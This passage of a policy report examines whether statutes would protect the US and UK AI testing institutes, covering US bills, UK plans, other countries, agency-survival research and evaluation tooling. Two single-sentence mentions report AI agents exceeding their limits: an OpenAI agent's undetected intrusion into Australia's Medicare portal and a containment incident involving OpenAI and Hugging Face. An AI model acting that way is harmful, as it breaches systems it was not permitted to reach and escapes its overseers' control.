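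## Would a firmer legal basis protect the institutes?

Congress has funded the US center since 2024 but has not passed a law requiring it to exist. This is partly why Howard Lutnick could rewrite its tasks in one statement, and why White House officials could start managing it without asking Congress. The UK institute has had friendlier ministers but is just as easy to change. The obvious remedy is to establish the institutes in law, and in June 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously to do this for the US center.

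### What a law can fix

A statute can require that an institute exist, and can set out its duties and its place in government. It can also give the institute's head a fixed term, limit the grounds for firing them and require the institute to publish its findings. A minister who dislikes these rules has to persuade the legislature to change them, which takes time and happens in public.

Funding is harder to protect. The US Congress usually passes an authorization, which permits spending up to some limit, and a separate appropriation, which provides the money, normally for one year. A body with a large authorization can therefore receive nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, still had its own statute when Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

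A law also can't guarantee good staff or a willing leader. It can let a testing body pay higher salaries, but engineers still have to want the job. A director with the legal power to publish a finding can still choose not to publish it.

Limits on firing officials have become less dependable in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened expert agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. The federation expects the decisions to increase partisan influence on agencies. Courts might treat a more junior official, such as the center's director, differently from a commissioner,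 but Congress can't rely on that.

### The bill to write the center into law

Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In the 16 June text, one heading uses "advancement and reliability", from the name Obernolte had wanted in 2025, and a table-of-contents entry still has "Standards and Innovation", from another name.

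The main clauses would work as follows:

- The commerce secretary must establish the center inside NIST within 60 days. The secretary may also study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency.
- The secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoints a director with suitable experience. The bill sets no term and no limits on dismissal.
- The director must test frontier systems from the United States and from adversaries, make voluntary agreements with developers, and help NIST write voluntary standards.
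- The White House must include the director in any process it convenes between agencies on AI policy. The director may also send advice straight to the National Security Council.
- The director may publish the center's evaluations but doesn't have to.
- The center may hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary.
- The center may share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries.
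- Congress authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.
- The center gets no power to make or enforce rules, and the whole section expires after five years.

The clause on meetings would have made the biggest difference in 2026, when the White House told the center to stay out of meetings with other agencies. The bill would have made that instruction unlawful where the White House had convened the process. The clause on foreign institutes would restore work with those institutes, which Lutnick left out of the center's tasks in 2025.

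The bill would have done little to prevent most of the other interference. The secretary could still have dropped Collin Burns after four days. Officials could still have pressed the director to stop publishing, since the bill leaves publication to the director's judgment and lets the secretary replace the director. Moving senior staff to the White House would have been harder to defend under a law that places the center in NIST, but an informal instruction to report to someone else might not break that law.

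One clause could even reduce what the public learns. The center would need a developer's consent to release information the developer had given it, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activity. Companies will share more with these protections. But the bill doesn't make clear whether the center's own test results would count as the developer's information when the developer supplied the model, and a company with a bad result would have an incentive to argue that they do.

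The five-year limit would force Congress to reconsider the center, which could gain a larger budget and stronger powers if it had done well. But a hostile Congress could end the center's legal protection by doing nothing, which is much easier than repealing a law. The secretary could then keep the center going, as now, or close it.

The House science committee mainly discussed money when it considered the bill on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, ten times what Congress had given the center for 2026. He also proposed removing the cap on technical experts. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, but not one that might endanger the bill later.

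### The FRONTIER Act

Four weeks later, Obernolte introduced a much more ambitious bill with five co-sponsors, for a total of three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Larger developers would have more duties, and each group in this table would also have the duties of the group above it.

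| Developer | Who is in the group | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report with each new model; tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
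| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The bill doesn't mention the center. It has a new under secretary of commerce for AI security write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section on the center. Under that draft, developers would have reported accidents to the center, which would also have licensed the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

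If both of Obernolte's later bills passed, the U.S. Commerce Department would have a testing center with no regulatory powers and a separate regulator that lacked its own testing staff. The secretary could make them work together, which would let the center keep its informal relations with companies while the regulator enforced the rules. Or the under secretary could hire a separate technical team and leave the center with little to do.

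The bill's most direct response to the events of June 2026 is a procedure for emergency orders. If the commerce secretary believes that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the process would be:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order restricting the model, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
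3. The secretary can then issue a final order for up to 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it on fresh findings.
4. Congress receives each order within three days. The secretary must publish the final ones, with redactions if needed, and the developer can challenge them in court.

No other official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable could have been challenged under this rule. But a president could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, and export controls can be imposed for many reasons.

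The procedure would also give published test methods some legal weight. If the secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, the secretary must apply them and include the results with the final order's written reasons. Because this duty applies only to published methods, it unfortunately gives the secretary a reason not to publish any.

Neither bill would protect all seven parts of the center's durability:

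| Part | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Protected for five years | Creates a different office |
| Mandate | Protected by a list of duties | Gives new powers to the under secretary |
| Money | Permits $20 million a year but doesn't provide it | Provides only fees to cover the cost of registration |
| Staff | Better pay for up to 15 experts | No provision |
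| Access to models | Still voluntary | A legal right for private verifiers, not for the center |
| Publication | Allowed, not required | Developers must publish audit results, with redactions |
| Independence | A place in White House meetings, but no protection for the director | Limits on emergency orders, but no protection for the under secretary |

The first bill does the most for the center's existence and mandate, which it had largely kept anyway, and the least for its publication and independence, which it mostly lost in 2026. Most under secretaries need the Senate's approval, but under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary alone would choose this one.

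### Support, objections and prospects

Writing the center into law has few declared opponents. The committee vote was unanimous, and OpenAI had asked for more support for the center by August. Other members of the U.S. Congress besides Obernolte and Trahan also have plans for it. S. 3952, a Senate bill, is one of several that would deal with an AI center as part of a larger package, and Representative Ted Lieu's H.R. 8516 has a section on the center under its 2025 name.

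The disputes are about the rules that might accompany a firmer legal basis. The Washington Examiner reported that some in the industry objected to the June draft's audits and data-sharing requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

That headline refers to the most divisive part, which would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act's version covers fewer subjects, chiefly safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it has no end date. California and New York already have laws on some of these subjects. Companies may accept audits to get a single national standard. People who expect little from Washington may see the bill as giving up working state laws for an office that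 any commerce secretary could neglect.

The sponsors presented the bill as limited. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, as saying that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, another supporter warned that time was running out to get AI policy right.

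The chance of passing a law shrank further in the autumn. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In August one of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September, with new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House was about to leave until early November, and some Democrats asked the speaker to delay the break until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

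Neither bill had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 expires and has to be reintroduced. A unanimous committee vote therefore doesn't protect the center by itself, although it would make a second attempt easier.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

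Oversight is easier than passing a law, because committees can question officials about the center without the president's consent, while a statute needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He might well accept a law that keeps the center open, but one that forced it to publish, or barred his staff from managing it, would take away control that his White House acquired only in 2026.

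### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto committed the party to binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year and make the institute an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund and oversee but don't run. Three months later he renamed the institute, but it remained part of his department.

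By October 2026 the nearest thing to an AI bill was the government's plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the changes would cover loss of control, the reporting of near misses and reviews of serious AI incidents. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told him that the effect would depend on which organizations had to report and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". Somebody also has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and Baker pointed out that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

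These changes could give the institute more information, but ministers did not present them as a legal basis for the institute. The version of Lord Holmes's private bill that he introduced in March 2025 would create a separate AI Authority to coordinate regulators. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help.

The best argument for separating the institute from its department is that its good record depends on the people in charge. Andy Burnham chose to publish its warning about loss of control, and his successor might not. An institute with its own board could more safely publish a finding that embarrassed ministers. Britain has a recent model in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose 2022 act stops ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

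But there are good reasons to leave the institute where it is. An outside body might find it harder to reach the prime minister quickly or to work with the intelligence agencies on secret material, and companies might treat it as a future regulator. Setting up a separate body would occupy senior staff for a year or more, just after the break-up of their old department. And ministers usually appoint the boards of arm's-length bodies, so they can undo a body's formal independence with a few appointments.

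Parliament could get some of the benefit without moving the institute. A short act could require the government to keep an institute, require the institute to publish its findings within a fixed time, and limit the reasons for withholding them. Where the institute was housed would then matter less.

Access to models is harder to guarantee by law. Muncaster reported that the institute lost access to new models in September 2026 when the US government blocked testing bodies outside the United States generally. A British law giving the institute a right to see models would have given American companies contradictory instructions from two governments, and they would probably have obeyed their own.

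### What has happened in other countries

The European Union has gone furthest in giving its AI body legal powers. The European Commission set up the AI Office inside one of its departments by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, passed the same year, gave the Commission powers over general-purpose models that neither the British nor the American body has, and the office carries them out. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

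South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within a state electronics research institute. A month later parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which names an AI safety research institute and sets out its tasks. But under the act the science minister "may" run one, so the institute is recognized in law but its existence isn't guaranteed.

Japan and Canada have no such law for their institutes. Japan's sits in a public agency for information technology, much as the US center sits in NIST. Canada's is part of the industry department and relies on national research organizations for much of its work.

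| Body | Legal basis | Mandate in 2025 and 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025; the act set August 2026 for the start of fines | The act fixes no budget |
| South Korea's institute | Named in the AI Basic Act | The act took effect in January 2026 | The act allows state funding but fixes no sum |
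| Japan's institute | Government decision | A 2025 law promoted AI without giving the institute a statute; a plan that December promised to strengthen it | Part of its host agency's funding |
| Canada's institute | Government decision | Continued after a change of prime minister in 2025 | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |

Canada's experience shows that a supportive government can keep an AI safety institute running without a law. The government's proposed AI law died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau two months later, but the institute survived both events. It doesn't follow that statutes don't matter, because Carney came from the same party as Trudeau and had no quarrel with the institute.

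The EU's AI Office is a clearer example of what a law adds, because companies can't escape its powers by leaving a voluntary agreement and a new commissioner can't revoke them just by announcing it. Legislators can still amend the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems while giving the AI Office more responsibility for products built on general-purpose models. That plan could strengthen the office while weakening parts of the act.

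European law is also weaker before a model's release. The AI Act mainly covers models put on the European market, so it is much harder to apply to a developer that keeps a model in-house or releases it only to American partners.

All these bodies belong to the international network that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. It began with nine countries and the EU as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK institute took over as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", which the Trump administration disliked, and "institutes", which had never described every member well.

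The network already ran joint tests, in which members compare methods and try models in different languages, so the new words in its name, "measurement" and "evaluation", described existing work. The network gained no power to inspect a model, and members remained free to leave. The less political name probably made it easier for the US center to stay. But the network couldn't restore Britain's access when Washington interrupted it in 2026, because that was up to the White House and the companies.

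### Spreading the work

Having more than one tester would also reduce the risk. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would organize private audits instead of doing all the testing itself. It compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, whose makers can't simply certify their own products. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, had hoped for nonpartisan testing when the US center moved closer to the White House.

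The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditing firms and accredit those that met them. AI companies that joined would pay fees, which would support the auditors and help new firms enter the market. When a company needed an audit, the clearinghouse would choose the auditor.

That last step is the main improvement on the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer would hire its own verifier from a list of licensed ones. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and would let the government revoke their licenses, but a verifier still has a reason to be lenient if the developer can hire a different one next year. The federation's plan removes much of that reason because the developer doesn't choose its verifier.

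Spreading the work among private auditors would also make political control harder. The White House stopped most of the US center's reports by instructing one small organization. It would have more trouble silencing five private firms, especially if their contracts required publication. Fees would give the auditors some income that didn't depend on Congress.

The clearinghouse would have its own weaknesses, however. A hostile administration could pressure it through accreditation rules or the choice of auditors, and the court decisions that worry the federation would apply to the clearinghouse's leaders too. Because the fees are voluntary, the company with the most to hide could stay out, and if a few large developers provided most of the money, they could threaten to leave.

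Private auditors would also struggle with the most sensitive tests. They can check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, or try to break a model's safeguards, but government scientists would still have to test whether a model can produce classified information, and officials would still decide how much of the results to release.

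## What does research on the survival of government bodies predict?

Governments have long given new bodies statutes, boards and expiry dates, and political scientists have counted how many of those bodies lasted. The two institutes are only three years old, so these counts are the closest thing to a long record of what could happen to them. The counts need to be interpreted carefully, because very few of the bodies counted resemble a small office that tests AI models.

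### Two counts that disagree

Herbert Kaufman, an American political scientist, made the first serious count of how many government agencies survive in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Of the 175 agencies he listed inside US government departments in 1923, he found 148 still there in 1973. Only 27, or 15%, had disappeared in half a century that included the Depression and a world war.

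In a very different result from a later count, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 US agencies that began work between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's short summary of the article.

Most of the disagreement comes from Kaufman's use of two snapshots, 1923 and 1973. Suppose a president created ten agencies in 1930, six closed by 1950, and the other four survived to 1973. Kaufman would have recorded four new agencies and no deaths. His 1923 list also left out every agency that had already died young. Lewis followed each agency from its first year, so he counted early deaths. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) adds that Kaufman's agencies mostly did the core work of the state,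 which governments rarely give up. Kaufman admitted that his selection favored continuity.

Lewis also defined termination fairly broadly. He counted an agency as terminated if it got a new name, a new location and new functions, even when its staff carried on elsewhere. The Wilson Quarterly gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy, which another board absorbed a year after its creation in 1973. Government work usually continues after the agency responsible for it is terminated.

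In 1994 Republicans promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department. After winning Congress, they closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. They dissolved the National Biological Service but moved most of its staff and functions to the Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, the third agency they had promised to abolish, continued to operate as it had since 1879.

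### From counts to yearly risk

These results are easier to compare as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that a body open at the start of a year will be terminated during that year. If four of the 100 bodies open on 1 January are terminated by 31 December, the hazard rate for that year is 4%.

When the rate is the same every year, a simple formula gives the share of bodies that survive:

S(t) = exp(−ht)

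Here t is the number of years, h is the hazard rate written as a fraction, and S(t) is the share of bodies that still exist after t years. "Exp" means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets.

About 85% of the agencies Kaufman studied survived 50 years, which fits a constant closure rate of about 0.335% a year (exp(−0.00335 × 50) ≈ 0.85). At that rate, about 97% of agencies would survive ten years. At a rate of 5% a year, about 61% would.

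Five percent is a reasonable figure to try because it lies between the averages from two larger studies. In Lewis's study, about 3.8% of agencies were terminated each year. Greasley and Hanretty's *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* found an average of about 7.4% a year among 723 British bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 organizations that appeared during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007.

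| Bodies | Number | Ended | Average yearly rate | Ten-year survival at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US departmental agencies alive in 1923 | 175 | 27 | 0.3% | 97% |
| US agencies founded 1946–1997 | 426 | 251 | 3.8% | 68% |
| New Deal organizations, founded 1933–1936 | 63 | 47 | 2.5% | 78% |
| British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 723 | 420 | 7.4% | 48% |

Except in the first row, the yearly rate is the number of deaths divided by the combined number of years the bodies existed.

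The New Deal row shows how an average termination rate can mislead. At a steady 2.5% a year, 78% of those organizations would have lasted ten years, but only slightly more than half did. Many ended early, and the survivors lasted for decades, which lowered the average.

Kaufman's rate is almost certainly too low for an AI institute, since it describes agencies that had already proved they could last. The 5% rate also fits poorly, because Lewis excluded research institutions and offices too small to appear in the US government's official directory. The US center does research and has about 30 people inside NIST, a much larger agency. If the center closed, a count like his would probably miss the closure because NIST would still exist. The British figures don't fit much better, since the UK institute is a division of a ministry and has never been at arm's length from ministers.

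The studies are more useful for showing which conditions raise or lower the risk.

### A change of president or minister

Lewis focused on what happens when an agency's opponents gain power. He estimated that the hazard rate was about 67% higher when the sitting president and the president at the agency's creation came from different parties. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders then controlled neither branch.

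The US center met both conditions in January 2025. Multiplying their effects gives a risk about 3.3 times what it would have been under a friendly president and a divided government. If that lower risk were 3% a year, the higher one would be about 10%, and the center would still have had an 82% chance of lasting two years. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, government will be divided again, which on Lewis's estimate should roughly halve the risk. His method would also class the new Democratic House as unfriendly to the center, because Republicans controlled the House when a Democratic administration created the center in 2023. But party labels are a crude measure of support for an agency, especially one with supporters in both parties.

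One of Lewis's cases, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, is closer to the institutes' work than the averages are. The bureau did research for the Department of Agriculture, and its history shows that a body can make enemies by publishing facts, even if it doesn't regulate anyone. Its unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices annoyed members of Congress, and Southern conservatives disliked its survey of a Mississippi community because of what it implied about race. A powerful farm lobby also opposed it. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and gave its functions to two other services.

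In Britain, however, Greasley and Hanretty found that the distance between a government's policies and those of the government that had created a public body had practically no effect on the body's risk of termination. They had expected a change of government to be especially dangerous because Britain has no separately elected president to block a hostile majority in Parliament. O'Leary (2015) studied the coalition government's 2010 cull of public bodies and also found no significant effect of political turnover.

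James, Petrovsky and colleagues found in *The Politics of Agency Death* that ministers ended agencies their predecessors had created, apparently to make their own mark, and were more likely to do so when media attention was heavy. They studied executive agencies, which deliver services under a ministry, between 1989 and 2012. Meeting performance targets did not protect an agency, and the replacements performed no better.

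Both findings can be true. James and colleagues looked at individual ministers as well as governments, and a minister may want to replace the work of a predecessor from the same party. They also studied a different kind of body, the executive agency, which is probably the better comparison for the UK institute because ministers can create or close one without an act of Parliament.

Conservative ministers created the UK institute and a Labour minister renamed it seven months after taking office, which looks like a mild case of a new minister wanting a visible change. But no minister is known to have tried to close it. The finding about performance is more worrying, because it implies that excellent testing may not protect the institute from a minister who wants something new. The attention that followed its November 2026 letter might make such a minister more likely to target it. James and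 colleagues found that agencies less reliant on the government's budget had some protection, but neither institute has much income of its own.

### Age

In the model Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or loyal, and learns from rare, visible events such as scandals or disasters. Because closing the agency is difficult and hard to undo, the politician waits until the bad events add up. The danger therefore comes later than in older theories of bureaucracy, in which an agency is most at risk at birth and becomes safer as it gathers allies.

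In their first year, few agencies accumulate enough bad events to be closed. After several years, the worst agencies have accumulated enough, and those that survive much longer are mostly ones that gave little cause for complaint. The hazard rate, which is the chance that a surviving agency is closed in a given year, should therefore start low, rise to a peak and then fall.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a revised version of Lewis's data, covering 398 agencies, and the risk followed roughly that shape. It peaked at about year five in the simplest analysis and somewhere between years five and twelve in others. But the evidence for the early rise is thin. In one of their tests, the difference between the first and fifth years only just met a lenient standard of statistical significance, and the risk looked as high in year two as in year five.

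Both institutes will turn five in November 2028. Americans elect a president that month, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. If the pattern holds for AI institutes, their riskiest years will begin just as both countries may be getting new leaders.

An obvious failure at that point would put an institute at risk of closure. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis, in which many of the lenders it oversaw collapsed. An institute that tested a model and missed a serious danger could face similar blame, even though it has no power to stop a release. Carpenter and Lewis expected closures to follow visible failures but did not test this.

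They also found that governments were less likely to close agencies when running a large deficit, and suggested that politicians short of money cannot afford the upfront costs of closure. This gives the US center little protection, because reassigning 30 people within NIST would cost almost nothing.

### Legal form and place in government

Lewis estimated that agencies with a statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those the executive created alone. Carpenter and Lewis found a similar difference between agencies founded by law and those founded by a department's own order, as the US center was. If that average applied to the center, a law would roughly halve its risk of ending in a given year.

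However, Congress tends to pass laws for agencies that already have strong support, so I can't attribute this to the law alone.

 That support may do much of the protecting, with or without a statute.

The New Deal organizations are a useful check because they were all created within four years under one president. The 25 that Congress founded by law lasted 36.9 years on average, while the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5. But Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of legal origin after controlling for other differences, such as whether an organization existed to relieve the poverty of the 1930s. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a real effect.

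The research also found no significant link between having an expiry date and a shorter life. Some organizations outlived the date in their founding documents. The five-year limit in Jay Obernolte's bill for the US center might therefore matter less than it appears, provided the center can persuade Congress it is still useful.

In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that a body's purpose mattered too. Regulators had about half the yearly risk of bodies that represented groups such as consumers, perhaps because abolishing a regulator makes a government's promises to investors look unreliable. Bodies that supplied expertise, which is the UK institute's main job, seemed to have about a quarter less risk, but this result was uncertain. O'Leary found that purely advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger in the 2010 cull.

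The evidence on where to place a body within government is harder to apply. Among the New Deal organizations, closeness to the president helped organizations survive for roughly the first four and a half years and hurt their chances after that. By a second measure of closeness, the turning point came at about 14 years. Independence from other agencies was a handicap at first and a protection after about five and a half years.

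On this pattern, the UK institute's move closer to the prime minister in 2026 should help it for now and could hurt it from about 2028. But Roosevelt stayed in office for 12 years, so organizations close to the president stayed close to the person who created them, whereas the UK institute has already worked under three prime ministers.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives governed it, with equal numbers from each party. Its staff wrote long studies on subjects from nuclear weapons to health care, usually setting out several options instead of recommending one.

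By 1995 the office had much of what is supposed to help an agency survive, including a statute and a bipartisan board. At 23 years old, it was well past the age when the risk of closure peaks. The government was divided and running a deficit, both of which are associated with lower risk in Carpenter and Lewis's results. Congress still closed the office by ending its funding.

The new Republican leadership presented the closure as a way to cut Congress's own budget. Carpenter and Lewis add that many Republicans resented the office for taking on subjects outside its original remit, such as health care. Critics also complained that its studies arrived too late to affect legislation, and some conservatives had not forgiven its skeptical work on President Reagan's missile defense plans. Some Republicans defended the office, but too few to save it.

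Closing the office saved about $22 million a year. Congress lost around 140 permanent staff and the outside experts who had worked with them. The office's roughly 750 studies remained available, but nobody was left to update them or answer a committee's questions about them.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so reviving the office would require only an appropriation. Supporters have failed to get one for decades. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried several times. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million for a restart, but the final budget did not include the money.

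By then, Congress had a partial substitute. The Government Accountability Office, its auditor, had set up a larger science and technology team that year. A review Congress had commissioned also recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of bringing back the old office. Opponents could reasonably say that a revived office would duplicate existing work. The old office also had no staff left to show what it could do, and few voters had ever heard of it.

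The US center would face the same risk under Obernolte's bill.

### When a body survives but its purpose changes

Lewis's data include the Office of Technology Assessment as one terminated agency but would leave out many other changes. He acknowledged that his total might be higher if he had counted agencies that became fundamentally different when their missions changed. Carpenter and Lewis likewise left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, arguing that such cases were rare and often led to formal closure later.

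In a 2010 essay on gradual institutional change, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguished four processes that help describe these quieter changes. The institutes' short history includes examples of all four.

| Process | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Trump's revocation of executive order 14110 |
| Layering | New rules or tasks join the old ones | The UK institute's criminal misuse team |
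| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes, so their effect changes | A flat budget while the number of models to test grows |
| Conversion | People in power use existing rules or bodies for new purposes | White House officials keeping the US center's findings for the government's own use |

Mahoney and Thelen argue that conversion is most likely when opponents have little power to block a change and the rules leave plenty of room for interpretation. Both are true of the institutes, which have broadly worded mandates and no statute.

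Ministers also have less to lose from converting an institute than from closing it. A minister who redirects an institute keeps its experts and its agreements with companies, and avoids having to defend a closure in public. A government that can get what it wants from a body has little reason to abolish it. Greasley and Hanretty raise a similar possibility, that British governments did not target bodies created by their opponents because those bodies had adapted enough to protect themselves.

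A count of terminated agencies misses those that survive but lose some of their work, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did. A Labour government created it after the food scares of the 1990s. According to press reports, the coalition that took office in 2010 considered abolishing it. The agency survived, but ministers took away its work on food labelling and on checking that food is what the label claims. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

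The survival formula can include this second risk. Suppose a body has a 5% yearly chance of termination and, separately, a 5% yearly chance of conversion. After ten years, the chance that it has avoided both is exp(−(0.05 + 0.05) × 10), or 37%. Counting only terminations would give 61%. Nobody has measured the rate of conversion for bodies like these, partly because researchers would have to judge when a purpose has changed enough to count as conversion.

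Under Lewis's rules, a new name alone does not end an agency, so neither institute died when it was renamed in 2025. Greasley and Hanretty give names more weight because they think a body's reputation is tied to its name, and that a new name can force it to start again. The UK institute kept its initials and its published record, which should have limited the damage. The US center has had three names in three years and, since June 2026, has had little chance to build a public reputation under the latest one.

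A later government can undo a conversion more easily than a termination. The US center still has testers, methods and agreements with five companies, so a new commerce secretary could let it publish again within weeks. Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment, which was terminated, could not rebuild it in three decades even though its statute remained valid.

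## How would a change in AI architecture affect the institutes?

A new kind of AI system could make an institute's methods and agreements less useful even if politicians left them unchanged. The effect would depend on how much each method or agreement relies on language models, which the institutes have mainly studied so far. In its first two years, the UK institute tested more than 30 advanced models, most of them general-purpose language models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

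### What the institutes own

| Asset | What it requires of the AI system | Reliance on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | It can answer written questions | High |
| Jailbreak methods | It responds to the wording of a request | High |
| Test software | It exchanges text, or can at least request commands | Mixed |
| Staff skills | It resembles systems the staff have studied | Mixed |
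| Cyber test environments | It can operate a computer | Low |
| Studies of help with dangerous biology | People can use it | Low |
| Agreements with companies | Its developer has signed one | Low |
| Security clearances | Nothing | None |
| Trust inside government | Nothing, as long as the findings are sound | None at first |

The test software gets a mixed score because its parts do different jobs. The UK institute's main tool is Inspect, a free program that gives a model its tasks and scores the results. AISI's website for the program, *Inspect*, describes it as a framework for testing large language models, with built-in features for writing prompts, holding long dialogues and having one model grade another. Most of these features would be little use with a system that didn't work through text, although outside programmers can add new ones.

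Inspect also manages sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an agent can run commands without reaching real systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and passes in the commands the model requests. This part should work with any system that can request a command, whatever its design. The same goes for much of the setup around Inspect, such as the computers that host models and the records of every call to a company's servers, which AISI described in a June 2026 handbook for other testers.

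The UK institute has helped the US center and two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandbox tools. Sharing saves a lot of work, but a new AI architecture that made these tools ineffective would disrupt several of the world's main testers at once.

Cyber ranges depend much less on the type of model. A range is a mock computer network that an agent tries to break into, and the result is whether it succeeds. In early 2026 the UK institute tested seven language models on two ranges it had built. These ranges would be just as useful for testing an agent that wasn't a transformer.

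Studies of dangerous biology can be similarly adaptable. Researchers compare how far one group gets with an AI system's help and another gets without it. The AI Security Institute has also gone beyond chatbots. In October 2026 it published a study of open protein models, which work with the building blocks of proteins instead of ordinary sentences. The study found that removing dangerous material from the models' training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Many protein models are transformers too, so the study is better evidence that the staff can handle an unfamiliar use of AI than an unfamiliar design.

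Biologists and security specialists at the institutes would still be able to use most of their expertise under a new architecture, but staff whose main skill is getting the best performance from chatbots would have more to relearn. Agreements with companies would remain useful as long as the same companies stayed ahead, but a new design might come from a developer that has never dealt with either institute.

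Security clearances and trust take years to establish, and neither depends on how a model works. When the UK institute had to improve its security in 2026, it could bring in the National Cyber Security Centre straight away. A new body would have had to build that relationship first.

### What the staff would have to rebuild

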